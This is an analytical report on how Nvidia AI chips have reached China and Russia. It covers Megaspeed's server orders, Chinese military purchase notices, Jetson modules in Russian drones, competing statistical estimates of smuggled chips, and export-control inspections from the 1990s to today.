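The evidence suggests that Megaspeed has Chinese owners but isn't conclusive. Megaspeed used to be called 7Road International and was a Chinese gaming company with ties to the state, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*. C4ADS describes a network of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China. Cotton's letter said that Megaspeed's chief executive lives in Shanghai, but neither that nor a Chinese shareholder would by itself show that the parent company is in China. Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had Chinese ties, according to Tom's Hardware's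 *Singapore company alleged to have helped China get USD2 billion*.

Internal company documents reveal much more about the customers. Reuters' *Megaspeed records uncover US$13bil in Nvidia deals involving Chinese firms* (2026) describes 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, totaling $13.3 billion. That total overstates the business done because it includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping deals.

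The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) lists the largest hardware orders that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, placed with Aivres. Aivres is a Californian server maker with ownership links to Inspur, a Chinese company on the US blacklist.

| Order | Value | Value per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 2,362 servers with H100s | $578 million | $245,000 |
| 1,088 servers with H100s | $265 million | $244,000 |
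| 2,248 servers with H200s | $547 million | $243,000 |
| 818 servers with H200s | about $199 million | $243,000 |
| 249 GB300 "computing modules" | $804 million | $3.2 million |

The modules' price suggests that they were 72-chip racks. If so, and if the servers held eight chips each, these orders add up to about 70,000 chips. C4ADS searched six months of university contracts and found 56 chips.

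Many of the machines seem to have been for Alibaba. Its Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, made a $445 million agreement for 2,248 computing modules, the same number as the H200 servers in one of the Aivres orders. The match suggests that Speedmatrix bought those servers to run them for Alibaba. Such rentals were generally lawful until November 2026, so the agreements could be part of a large, legitimate business. Reuters couldn't establish which deals went ahead, who ended up using the equipment or whether anyone had obtained licences.

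Some of the chips may have left Malaysia. Bloomberg's reporting, as Epoch AI summarises it, implies that Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres hold tens of thousands fewer chips than it imported. Megaspeed also had projects in Indonesia and Thailand, which could account for part of the gap. In November 2026 Malaysia's trade ministry began checking with customs whether Speedmatrix had re-exported any chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026). That check should catch openly declared re-exports but may well miss servers that left in unmarked boxes or under another description.

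Later that month, Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reported that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper, in a Shanghai data centre linked to Huang, Megaspeed's founder. This is much stronger evidence that restricted chips reached China than a gap in an inventory, but the link to Huang doesn't show that the chips came from Megaspeed's stock. Comparing their serial numbers with Aivres's shipping records would probably show whether they did.

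### What the Chinese military has asked for

Researchers were reading Chinese military purchase notices before the US government restricted any chip by its performance. In 2022 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Silicon Twist*, a study of 66,000 purchase records that military units and state defence companies had posted in 2020. It identified 24 contracts for 97 AI chips in total. American companies, including Nvidia, Intel and Xilinx, had designed nearly all of the chips, and the researchers found no orders for high-end Chinese AI chips.

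CSET doubted that the US government could solve this by blacklisting military buyers. The Chinese army often bought finished systems from universities and private companies, which could buy American chips freely. The chips were also hard to track because, CSET wrote, "chips in transit do not carry an easily observable signature" (quoted in Defense One, 2022). CSET proposed controls based on a chip's features and warned that a complete embargo would alienate allies and harm the American industry. The October 2022 rule set its limits by performance and applied them to all of China.

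In July 2024 the logistics department of China's Central Military Commission announced that it planned to buy servers with H100s to train large AI models, according to Burgiss. In January 2025 it sought another server with eight H100s and specified "genuine licensed products". It presumably meant that the products should not be counterfeit, rather than that they needed an export licence, because an American exporter had almost no chance of getting one for the sale.

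For the data company WireScreen, Costello (2026) analysed more than 3,800 military and government notices in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*. According to The Wire China's *How the PLA has tried to get around chip export controls*, army units and academies asked for specific models 540 times between 2019 and 2025, and nearly half of those requests were for the A100 or A800. Some requests were easy to miss, such as one from a signals-intelligence unit in Nanjing that included four Nvidia workstations in a building contract worth 2.56 million yuan.

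The notices record demand and, in some cases, a supplier's agreement to deliver, but they don't record deliveries. They therefore don't establish what Costello told the *New York Times*, that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military. The 540 requests aren't a count of chips either, because one request may cover many chips and a unit that fails to find a supplier may post the same request again.

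Failed purchase requests are useful evidence that an export control is working, which court records rarely show because nobody prosecutes a purchase that the buyer gave up on. After the controls of 2022 and 2023, the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, a military research institute, had to cancel some of its tenders for American AI hardware and repost them in another form, according to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026). Costello estimated that the military took about a year to adapt by relaxing its technical requirements, buying through shell companies and renting chips in commercial data centres.

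Some notices also describe what the hardware is for. In January 2024 a military cyber unit in Beijing wanted four A100 servers that could run hashcat, a program for cracking passwords. McFaul and Bresnick report in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that a military laboratory asked in May 2025 for sixteen H100s for research on modelling electromagnetic and infrared signals. Another unit wanted 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer and required the supplier to be able to provide V100s or A100s. These notices, each issued by the intended user, are the clearest public statements of intended military use.

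| Study | Date of notices | Notices examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | 2020 | 66,000 | 24 contracts for 97 AI chips |
| Costello | 2019–2025 | Over 3,800 | 540 requests for specific models |
| McFaul and Bresnick | 2023–2026 | Thousands | Hundreds of requests for US-designed AI hardware |
| C4ADS | July 2025–January 2026 | Not stated | At least 56 chips bought by universities and institutes |

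The figures can't show a trend, since each team searched different notices and counted different things. They also leave out classified purchases, which probably include the most important ones. Outsiders can't easily check the results. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) drew on more than 9,000 AI-related requests, but the originals are no longer online, and CSET withheld the references because the documents are sensitive. Most requests were for small projects lasting three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. The open notices may therefore give a fair picture of military experiments but not of larger projects.

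Chinese companies that Nvidia lists as partners also appear in the notices. Since 2022 at least 23 of them have won contracts to supply military-linked organisations on the US Entity List, according to The Wire China's *Nvidia's China partners and the PLA*. There is no proof that all of these contracts included Nvidia products. One partner, Sitonholy, won a contract in 2022 to supply accelerators to a military cyber unit, and the Commerce Department blacklisted it in 2024. Nvidia says it has not done business with Sitonholy for several years.

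In April 2026 the House Select Committee on China published *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*, a report on how Chinese organisations get advanced computing power. Its evidence on smuggling came largely from criminal cases, such as that of ALX Solutions, a Californian company accused of sending at least 21 shipments through Singapore and Malaysia while companies in Hong Kong and China paid for them. But its largest numbers are for channels that were legal at the time. ByteDance, for example, was reportedly using about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia through a cloud company, and no study of tenders has found chips on that scale.

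The committee also obtained documents from Nvidia. Its chairman, John Moolenaar, wrote in January 2026 that Nvidia had given the Chinese AI company DeepSeek extensive technical help with models that the Chinese military later used (Nellis, 2026, *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*). In the tenders, McFaul and Bresnick found one unit that wanted a DeepSeek model for translation and flight-path analysis, and another that wanted one to control a group of unmanned vehicles. A military unit can therefore benefit from Nvidia's chips without buying any, and a search of the tenders for chip names would miss this.

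### Small modules in Russian drones

Ukrainian investigators have the most direct evidence of use, because they can take weapons apart. Gerut reports that Ukraine's National Agency for Corruption Prevention counted 2,797 foreign parts in the Russian weapons it analysed, 72 per cent of them American. Most are cheap, common parts such as microcontrollers and power-management chips. AI accelerators make up only a small share of the nearly 1 trillion chips sold worldwide each year.

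The Nvidia product found in drones is the Jetson, a complete small computer for robots and cameras. In 2023 the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, listed a Jetson TX2 among the parts of the Lancet, a Russian drone that dives onto its target. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service reported a newer module, the Jetson Orin, on a Chinese-made board in a Russian attack drone called the V2U. The service said that the V2U can navigate by comparing camera images with the ground below, so jamming its satellite navigation doesn't stop it, and that it can pick out targets by itself. The same month, a Ukrainian general described a Jetson Orin in a version of the Shahed, an Iranian-designed attack drone.

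There isn't much doubt that some Russian drones carry Jetsons. Ukraine has an interest in publicising American parts because it wants its allies to tighten their sanctions on Russia, but investigators photograph the circuit boards, and other specialists can check the markings. Nobody knows how many drones carry Jetsons, because most of them have blown up and investigators can't examine a representative sample.

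Markings also help a little in tracing a chip's route. A date code gives the earliest date the chip could have left the factory, so a part made in 2024 can't have come from stocks that Russia built up before the 2022 invasion. If the maker has kept good records, a lot or serial number can identify the chip's first customer. After that, tracing depends on distributors and online shops, and it often ends there.

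A Jetson is much harder to follow than a server for several reasons:

- An Orin module of the smaller type is smaller than a bank card and fits in an envelope. An eight-chip server weighs about 130 kg.
- Nvidia's cheapest Orin kit costs $249, so a buyer can order one online with a credit card. A server order worth hundreds of thousands of dollars usually goes through a sales team and may prompt a check.
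- Hobbyists, universities and makers of farm robots and delivery drones all buy Jetsons, so an order for 50 looks normal.
- A server needs a data centre, which inspectors can visit. A Jetson runs on a battery, and the drone that carries it may be destroyed within weeks.

The law also makes tracing harder. The Orin modules are far below the 4,800 TPP limit for AI chips, so a dealer can ordinarily sell them to a civilian customer in China without a licence. A sale to Russia normally needs a licence, which BIS would almost certainly refuse. A reseller in Shenzhen who ships modules to Russia breaks US law, but Nvidia's sale to its distributor was legal, and every other sale before the last one may well have been legal too.

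A lawsuit in Texas may test how far a maker is responsible for such sales. Ukrainian victims of Russian strikes are suing Texas Instruments, AMD, Intel and the distributor Mouser, but not Nvidia, over parts in drones and missiles. The companies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that they hadn't made the sales in question.

The Chinese army has also tried to buy Nvidia chips for a robot dog, according to a Business Insider review described in Neowin's *China's military reportedly tried to acquire Nvidia chips for AI servers*. A robot dog runs on a battery, so the buyer probably wanted a low-power module like Nvidia's Jetson.

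There is little evidence of Nvidia hardware in Iran. CAIS Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, a campaign page for a bill on tracking chips, states in one line that smugglers have taken chips there but gives no quantity or model. The Shenzhen vendor who told reporters that he sells to Iranians gave no figures either. A Jetson module in a Shahed, an Iranian-designed drone, may not have passed through Iran, since Russia builds Shaheds itself.

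### Nvidia's comparison with jetliners and pickup trucks

According to the CAIS Action Fund, Nvidia has replied to findings like these by saying that commercial chip sales are no more of a threat to national security than uncontrolled products such as "commercial jetliners and consumer pickup trucks". The fund is an opponent of Nvidia and the quotation's original context is unclear, so it would be unfair to rely too heavily on the exact words. But Nvidia has made the underlying argument elsewhere. Its spokesperson John Rizzo told the *New York Times* that China has enough domestic chips for all its military needs, "with millions to spare", and that advanced AI systems use networks of 100,000 chips or more. A spokesperson told The Wire China it was silly to suggest that the Chinese army relied on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs".

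Jetliners are a poor example because their export is controlled and they are far easier to track than chips. The United States bars their sale to Russia and Iran, and in 2025 it stopped exports of engines for China's C919 airliner for several weeks. An AI chip can run for years in a locked room without any contact with Nvidia, while an airliner has a public registration, lands at airports where people can see it, and needs certified parts from its maker throughout its life.

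The pickup truck is a better comparison for the Jetson, because armies use both, civilians buy far more of them, and no maker can track each one. An army that can't get one brand of pickup can buy another that does the job about as well, but Nvidia's chips may be harder to replace. Chinese military units kept requesting them by name for years, even though Chinese regulations encourage the units to buy domestic products, which suggests that they didn't consider the alternatives equally good. Habit may explain part of this, since moving software written for Nvidia's chips to other chips takes work. Other units did award contracts for systems with Huawei chips. The purchase notices therefore suggest a preference for Nvidia, at least for some jobs, but don't show that the military depends on it.

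Rizzo's point about scale is right for training the largest AI models, and the published tenders contain nothing close to 100,000 chips. But it is less relevant to the jobs the notices describe. The standard in the 1990s studies was the smallest computer that would do a military job, and the laboratory that wanted sixteen H100s presumably thought sixteen were enough. "A few dozen" also looks low as a measure of demand. If the servers for password cracking held eight chips each, that request and the laboratory's total 48 chips. It is not known how many of those chips arrived, if any.

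## Estimates of how many chips have been smuggled

Court records and purchase notices cover only the chips that somebody noticed. A national total also has to include the rest, and no company or government has a list of those. Exporters have little reason to check their customers more closely than the law requires. BIS had just six export control officers for all of East, South and South-East Asia, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), and it reportedly can't investigate freely inside China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion (Bloomberg Law, *Nvidia CEO Sees No Evidence of AI Chip Diversion Into China*, 2025), but he told senators in December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate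 scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026).

Researchers estimate the total number of smuggled chips from quantities they can partly observe. They might multiply the number of Chinese sellers by the number of chips each one sells in a year. Nobody knows either number exactly, so the researchers give each a range and decide which values within it are more likely. They then run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a value from each range at random, multiplies the two, and repeats this many thousands of times. The median is the middle result, and the 90 per cent range leaves out the lowest and highest 5 per cent. Repeating the draw more often makes the arithmetic more exact but adds no information about smuggling, so the estimate will still be wrong if the researchers chose the wrong ranges.

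### Sellers and orders in the Chinese market

Most of the market data comes from journalists who contacted sellers in 2024. The *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors in July and spoke to 25 of them. In August the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell restricted chips, and spoke to 11. One vendor told the paper that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order for 2,000.

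The policy analyst Gregory Allen wrote in testimony to Congress that The Information had interviewed people from eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of H100 deals worth over $100 million. At $50,000 per chip, that would be at least 16,000 chips. Epoch AI's list of cases includes only three broker deals of that size, so either Allen's account is overstated or the list omits most of these networks.

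Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for servers with restricted chips and 75 for single cards. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for card listings. If every listing had the average stock, the total would be about 98,000 chips, and Grunewald and Fist put it at around 100,000 as of December 2024. They call these data patchy and probably unreliable. Some listings may be fake, and two dealers can advertise the same chips. But the search would also miss orders from big buyers, who usually negotiate in private.

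The best-known figure for 2025 is from the *Financial Times*, which reported that smugglers brought at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China in about three months after Washington restricted the H20 that April (Ars Technica, *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, 2025). Epoch AI converts this to about 24,000 chips, assuming that slightly more than half were B200s.

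According to Lawfare, Steve Burke, who edits the hardware site Gamers Nexus, traced the whole smuggling chain in a three-hour documentary and found people in mainland China who would discuss the trade on the record. Interviews like these leave little doubt that the market exists, but they are less useful for estimating its size, because reporters mostly meet sellers who advertise, and sellers have reasons to exaggerate.

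### From alleged diversions to a total

Epoch AI published the most detailed estimate in April 2026. It separately estimated how many chips were leaving legitimate supply chains and how many were on sale in China. The two totals should roughly agree, because smugglers have to get a chip out of the legitimate chain before anyone can sell it in China.

Epoch AI counts computing power in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100. An H200 counts as 1, a B200 as about 2.5, an A100 as about a third, and an H20 as 0.15.

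The estimate of diversion starts from 12 alleged cases in 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Supermicro case, with 141,000 H100-equivalents, and the Megaspeed case, with 111,000, make up almost 90 per cent of that total. One of the other ten cases involves a college student with six chips.

The two large figures are estimates, not counts of smuggled chips. For Supermicro, Epoch AI calculated how many chips the $2.5 billion that one customer spent would buy. For Megaspeed, it started from press reports that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had catalogued about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. It treated the remaining 50,000 as possibly diverted.

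Epoch AI then adjusts the alleged numbers downward. It assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and that between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips did. It also keeps only about 80 per cent of the total to allow for false or exaggerated reports.

A simplified version with a single value for each input shows how the model works. Three-quarters of the Supermicro figure is 106,000 and half of the Megaspeed figure is 56,000. The other cases add 30,000. Taking 80 per cent of the sum leaves about 153,000 H100-equivalents of credible diversion. The last step scales this up for cases that nobody has found:

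total = credible alleged diversion ÷ detection rate

| Share of smuggled computing power that comes to light | Estimated total (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 612,000 |
| 80% | 191,000 |

Epoch AI's full simulation of diversion gives a median estimate of about 530,000, with a 90 per cent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The simplified version gives nearly the same range when only the detection rate varies, so most of the uncertainty comes from that rate.

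Epoch AI based its median of 25 per cent partly on research into tax evasion, where the detection rate is about 25 per cent, and corporate fraud, where it is about 33 per cent. It expects a higher rate for chips than for some other smuggled goods because catching a repeat offender can reveal years of earlier deals. The argument is sensible, but it doesn't yield a specific rate. Tax authorities can audit a random sample of taxpayers to estimate how much evasion they normally miss, but nobody has done anything similar for chips.

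Epoch AI also gives two ranges for the detection rate: 10 to 80 per cent in the main text, and 10 to 60 per cent, with nearly the same median, in a footnote. In the simplified version, a rate of 60 per cent gives a total of 255,000, compared with 191,000 at 80 per cent. The discrepancy therefore affects the low end of the estimate but hardly changes the middle.

A larger problem is that the model applies one detection rate to cases of every size. Dividing the Supermicro case by 25 per cent implies that three times as much smuggling of that kind remains undetected. But a customer who spends $2.5 billion is more likely to attract attention than a dealer who sells 50 chips a month. If the two largest cases are the only ones of their size, and investigators find a quarter of the rest, then the two largest contribute 129,000 H100-equivalents after discounts and the smaller cases 96,000. The total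 of 225,000 is less than half of Epoch AI's median for diversion.

This alternative is probably too low. According to Epoch AI, BIS put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the customer long before prosecutors made the case public, so there may be other large, undisclosed investigations. Even so, Epoch AI sounds too confident in calling a true total above 300,000 almost certain. If its diversion results have the usual skewed shape, there is roughly a one in five chance that the total is lower.

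### From sellers to a total

Epoch AI's estimate of resale follows Grunewald and Fist, who multiplied the number of sellers by the average number of chips each one sold. Journalists had found about 70 sellers, and Grunewald and Fist assumed that the real number might be half or double that, giving a range of 38 to 150. They assumed that sellers averaged between 17 and 1,000 chips a month, or about 200 to 12,000 a year. With 75 sellers and 1,600 chips per seller a year, which are close to the geometric means of these ranges, the total is 120,000 chips a year.

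The evidence for sales per seller is much weaker than the evidence for the number of sellers. When Grunewald and Fist averaged the news reports, they got about 200 chips per seller per year, the bottom of their range. At that rate, 75 sellers would move only 15,000 chips. The researchers extended the range upward because journalists had also described single orders for 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and because the most professional smugglers may have avoided reporters. Both reasons are fair, but they mean most of the estimated chips come from large sellers that journalists know very little about.

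For 2025, Epoch AI widened its range for the number of sellers to between 20 and 200, because fewer journalists had counted them that year. It also allowed for a few very large sellers during the H20 restriction, because the *Financial Times* had described one firm with sales of almost $400 million. It assumed that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through dealers, and scaled the total up to include buyers who arrange their own imports. This gave a median estimate of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

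The range also depends on how a simulation draws each seller's volume. Grunewald and Fist drew one average for the whole market in each run, so sellers were all large or all small, and the results varied very widely. If a simulation draws every seller's volume separately, the large and small ones mostly cancel out, and the range becomes too narrow. Epoch AI took an approach in between, varying each seller's volume individually but also applying a shared factor that raises or lowers everyone's sales.

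### Blending the two

Epoch AI combined the estimates by taking a weighted average of a result from each side, with more weight on diversion, and repeating this many times. The median of these averages is 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI puts the median at about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

The blend is closer to the resale median of 700,000 than to the diversion median of 530,000, even though diversion has more weight, because both sets of results have a long tail of very high values. Suppose that two estimates each have an equal chance of being 1, 2 or 9, so that each has a median of 2. Averaging one random draw from each gives nine equally likely combinations, and the median of their averages is 5, because a single high draw is enough to pull an average up.

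Averaging also narrows the range, because the two draws in a pair are rarely both extreme. That is reasonable if the two estimates have independent errors, but these are only partly independent because they rely on much the same journalism. If Epoch AI had pooled all the results instead of averaging them in pairs, the median would have been between 530,000 and 700,000, and the range would have been nearly as wide as those of the separate estimates.

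### Earlier estimates and ChinaTalk's

The early forecasts were far lower. In *AI chip smuggling into China*, published in October 2023 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Grunewald and Aird (2023) expected smugglers to bring hundreds of restricted chips into China that year. They also estimated how many chips smugglers could bring in during 2025 if they tried to work on a large scale and governments did nothing new to stop them. Their median was 5,500 chips, with a 95 per cent range of 150 to 200,000.

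*Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimated that thousands to tens of thousands of chips were smuggled a year. It modeled smugglers buying small batches through shell companies, or large ones through real cloud companies set up as fronts.

Grunewald and Fist used the same two routes in their estimate for 2024, which CNAS published in 2025. The median had risen to about 140,000 chips, mainly because journalists had since found so many sellers. They were almost sure that smugglers were using shell companies but gave only a 20 per cent chance that cloud fronts were also important. Given the evidence from 2026, that 20 per cent looks too low, at least for 2025. Two big buyers account for most of the computing power in Epoch AI's cases. One is a cloud company, and the other allegedly faked leases for data-centre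 space.

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, added an estimate for 2025. Epoch AI dates it to April 2025, which must be a mistake because the article covers all of 2025 and describes the Supermicro charges of March 2026 as recent news. ChinaTalk must have published it between those charges and Epoch AI's report of 29 April 2026.

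The table uses Epoch AI's conversions between chips and H100-equivalents, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets.

| Period | Estimate | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Grunewald and Fist | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| 2024 | Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
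| 2025 | Epoch AI | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| Both years | Grunewald and Fist plus ChinaTalk | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Both years | Epoch AI | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The estimates differ less in the number of chips than in H100-equivalents because they are based on different mixes of chip models. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed that 83 per cent of the smuggled chips were H100s or H200s. In the CNAS estimate, the share was about 67 per cent, and most of the rest were A100s. For 2025, Epoch AI assumed more B200s and B300s than ChinaTalk did.

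ChinaTalk's total of 452,000 has two small faults. ChinaTalk counted each of the 140,000 chips from 2024 as one H100-equivalent, although Epoch AI puts the CNAS figure at 103,000 H100-equivalents. The range is also too wide because ChinaTalk added the two years' low ends to get the lower limit and their high ends to get the upper one. The true total would reach either limit only if both years were extreme in the same direction.

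A single case can change an estimate considerably. Before the Supermicro charges, ChinaTalk's simulation gave a median of 240,000 for 2025. Afterwards, ChinaTalk raised the lower limit on smuggling, and the median rose to 312,000. The smuggling had already happened, so the 30 per cent increase came entirely from prosecutors making a case public. Epoch AI's figures have grown too. Its earlier article *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* mentioned only "tens of thousands" of smuggled chips.

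The totals roughly agree, but the three estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure for 2024 and a similar simulation for 2025, and Epoch AI took its seller ranges from the same paper. Grunewald, Fist and ChinaTalk's analyst, Aqib Zakaria, also gave Epoch AI feedback on its report.

ChinaTalk did compare its work with an independent calculation. It estimated that China had access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents in all:

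| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 |
| Legal imports | 460,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |

A colleague separately estimated how much computing power Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and also reached about 2.8 million. The match supports the overall total but is weak evidence for the smuggling estimate, which is only 16 per cent of it. ChinaTalk could be wrong by 200,000 smuggled chips and the two totals would still be close. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips is about a third of China's computing power, a larger share partly because its total excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

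None of these figures shows how many smuggled chips still work. Some have failed, and Nvidia doesn't repair them. Epoch AI got its quarterly figures mostly by dividing each year's total according to chip production and the dates of the H20 restriction, so they can't show whether a particular arrest or new rule reduced smuggling.

### Chips that may appear twice

Some of the chips that reporters saw on sale in China probably came from the diversion cases. Prosecutors traced $510 million worth of Supermicro servers to China in spring 2025, the same period as the *Financial Times*'s $1 billion figure. Epoch AI notes that resale prices can be 1.5 to 2 times the original price. At those prices, the servers would have sold for $765 million to $1 billion, so this one scheme could account for most of the newspaper's figure.

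Epoch AI averages the two sides instead of adding them, so that overlap doesn't inflate its total. But the agreement between the two sides is less convincing, because both may partly reflect the same shipments.

Overlap among the diversion cases would be more serious, because Epoch AI adds those together. It treated Megaspeed and the Supermicro buyer, Company-1, as separate, noting that Megaspeed reportedly had other suppliers. But according to The Straits Times, the December 2026 indictment charges Shuwei Shao, who allegedly financed Megaspeed's servers, over the same $2.5 billion scheme as the Supermicro defendants.

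A link between the companies doesn't prove that Epoch AI counted any chips twice. It based its Megaspeed figure on that company's imports and its Supermicro figure on Company-1's purchases, so a server would be counted twice only if it were in both sets of records. That might happen if Company-1 passed machines on to Megaspeed before they went to China. In the worst case, every missing Megaspeed chip is already in the Supermicro figure, and removing Megaspeed would reduce the simplified total from 612,000 to about 434,000 H100-equivalents at a detection rate of 25 per cent. The blended estimate would fall by less, because its resale side doesn't use either case.

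The new charges could also raise the estimate. If the alleged order for more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company went ahead and wasn't part of Company-1's purchases, Epoch AI's list is missing about 8,000 chips. The charges also make it more likely that Megaspeed's customers received servers in China, so an assumed range that starts at zero may now be too cautious. Without serial numbers, it is impossible to say whether the charges raise or lower the estimate overall.

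### Measuring by random inspection

Inspectors could replace much of this guesswork by checking chips at random. CNAS worked out in 2023 how many they would need to check. If *N* chips are missing out of a stock of *S*, the chance that a randomly chosen chip is where it should be is 1 − *N*/*S*. To be confident to a level *p* that fewer than *N* are missing, inspectors have to find every chip in a sample of

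*n* = ln(1 − *p*) ÷ ln(1 − *N*/*S*)

If 10,000 chips were missing from a stock of 1 million, inspectors would need to check a random sample of 229 to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting that any were missing. CNAS proposed repeating the check every six months.

The calculation assumes that BIS has a register of who owns each chip, which CNAS wanted it to set up, and that owners can't fool inspectors with replicas or borrowed serial numbers. Even a small sample would then be informative. Epoch AI's median estimate implies that 3 per cent of the world's computing power has been smuggled. If the same share of registered chips were missing, inspectors who checked 229 of them would expect to find about seven gone.

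## Inspections and testimony: what makers can learn about their customers

Random inspection works only if inspectors can get to the machines and identify them. In 1997 Congress required the Commerce Department to visit every computer above 2,000 Mtops exported to a tier 3 country such as China or Russia. GAO's 1999 and 2000 audits show how much officials learned by asking exporters before a sale and visiting customers after it.

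### Notices and visits in the 1990s

GAO reported in September 1999 that exporters had notified the Commerce Department of 938 planned computer exports between February 1998 and March 1999. The reviewing agencies let 828 go ahead, returned 9 as incomplete and asked for a licence application for 101. Commerce approved 16 of those applications, denied 6 and returned the other 79 without a decision, usually because the exporter had withdrawn or hadn't supplied more information in time. Returning the applications blocked those sales, but some exporters then sold the customer a computer below 2,000 Mtops, which needed no licence.

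The agencies sometimes knew things about a customer that an exporter probably didn't. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency objected to 29 exports to Chinese telecommunications customers because its officials believed the customers had close ties to the army, though a computer maker may have known them only as telephone companies.

Nine of the objections concerned customers who had already received such computers without a licence. Commerce noted that these were only 2.6 per cent of the earlier unlicensed exports, while GAO took the nine objections as a sign that the reviews were working. Four of the nine customers were in India, where the agencies were applying new sanctions after the nuclear tests of May 1998, so the earlier sellers hadn't necessarily missed anything. On the other hand, the count includes only customers who came back for another machine.

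GAO reported in November 1999 that the government had approved 4,092 computers and processor upgrades for tier 3 countries since November 1997, 1,924 of them for China, though exporters may not have shipped them all. GAO estimated that 141 were going to possibly sensitive users, because they had needed a licence despite being rated below 7,000 Mtops. India accounted for 79 of the 141 and China for 48, although China had 17 times as many approvals as India. Chinese buyers were probably not that much more likely to be civilian than Indian ones, so the estimate seems to depend heavily on which countries the agencies were worried about.

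For the visits after delivery, Commerce usually sent two agents abroad for two or three weeks, or asked staff at an embassy. They noted the computer's serial number, looked for added processors and asked who could use the machine remotely. They also considered whether the site had tighter security than a commercial business would need. GAO's figures for the first year are:

| Destination | Computers exported | Computers checked | Share checked |
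|---|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Israel | 82 | 42 | 51% |
| Russia | 33 | 21 | 64% |
| India | 29 | 20 | 69% |
| United Arab Emirates | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| 14 other countries | 35 | 9 | 26% |
| Total | 390 | 104 | 27% |

Commerce told Congress that all 104 checks were favourable, but it left out one that was still open, in which inspectors had found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user. With those two included, about 2 per cent of the computers that inspectors followed up had apparently been diverted. The programme barely operated in China.

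China refused visits to the 105 computers that arrived before its June 1998 agreement with Commerce. Another 82 arrived later without the Chinese certificate that the agreement called for, and Commerce didn't require exporters to get one until 1999. GAO told the Senate in May 2000 that, under the agreement, a Chinese ministry would carry out any visit, American officials could attend only by invitation, and China would allow no visit more than six months after a computer arrived. Goodman and colleagues expected vendors to start losing track of machines after about two years, so the visits would have stopped long before resale was most likely.

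GAO also told the Senate that the visits could confirm where a computer was but not what it was computing. Officials at the Energy Department, which runs the American weapons laboratories, said a computer's use was easy to hide. Experts could examine the data inside the machine, but this would be expensive and intrusive. The government made only limited efforts to monitor use and relied largely on exporters to do it.

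### The Commerce Department's checks today

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, 1,786 of them after shipment, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Officers posted to embassies and consulates did about 88 per cent of the checks. The checks cover all the civilian goods with military uses that BIS controls, so only some concerned chips.

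BIS already makes more post-shipment checks than random sampling would need. Checking 229 chips twice a year, as in the example based on the CNAS formula, would take about a quarter as many visits, even if every chip were at a different site. Getting a complete register of chips to sample from would be harder. Rather than sampling at random, BIS picks shipments that look risky, which is a sensible way to catch offenders but can't show how common diversion is.

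The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) found weaknesses in how BIS selected high-risk shipments, recorded the results of checks and pursued likely violators. The audit covered exports that might reach Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023, so BIS may do better with AI chips today. BIS agreed with four of the six recommendations.

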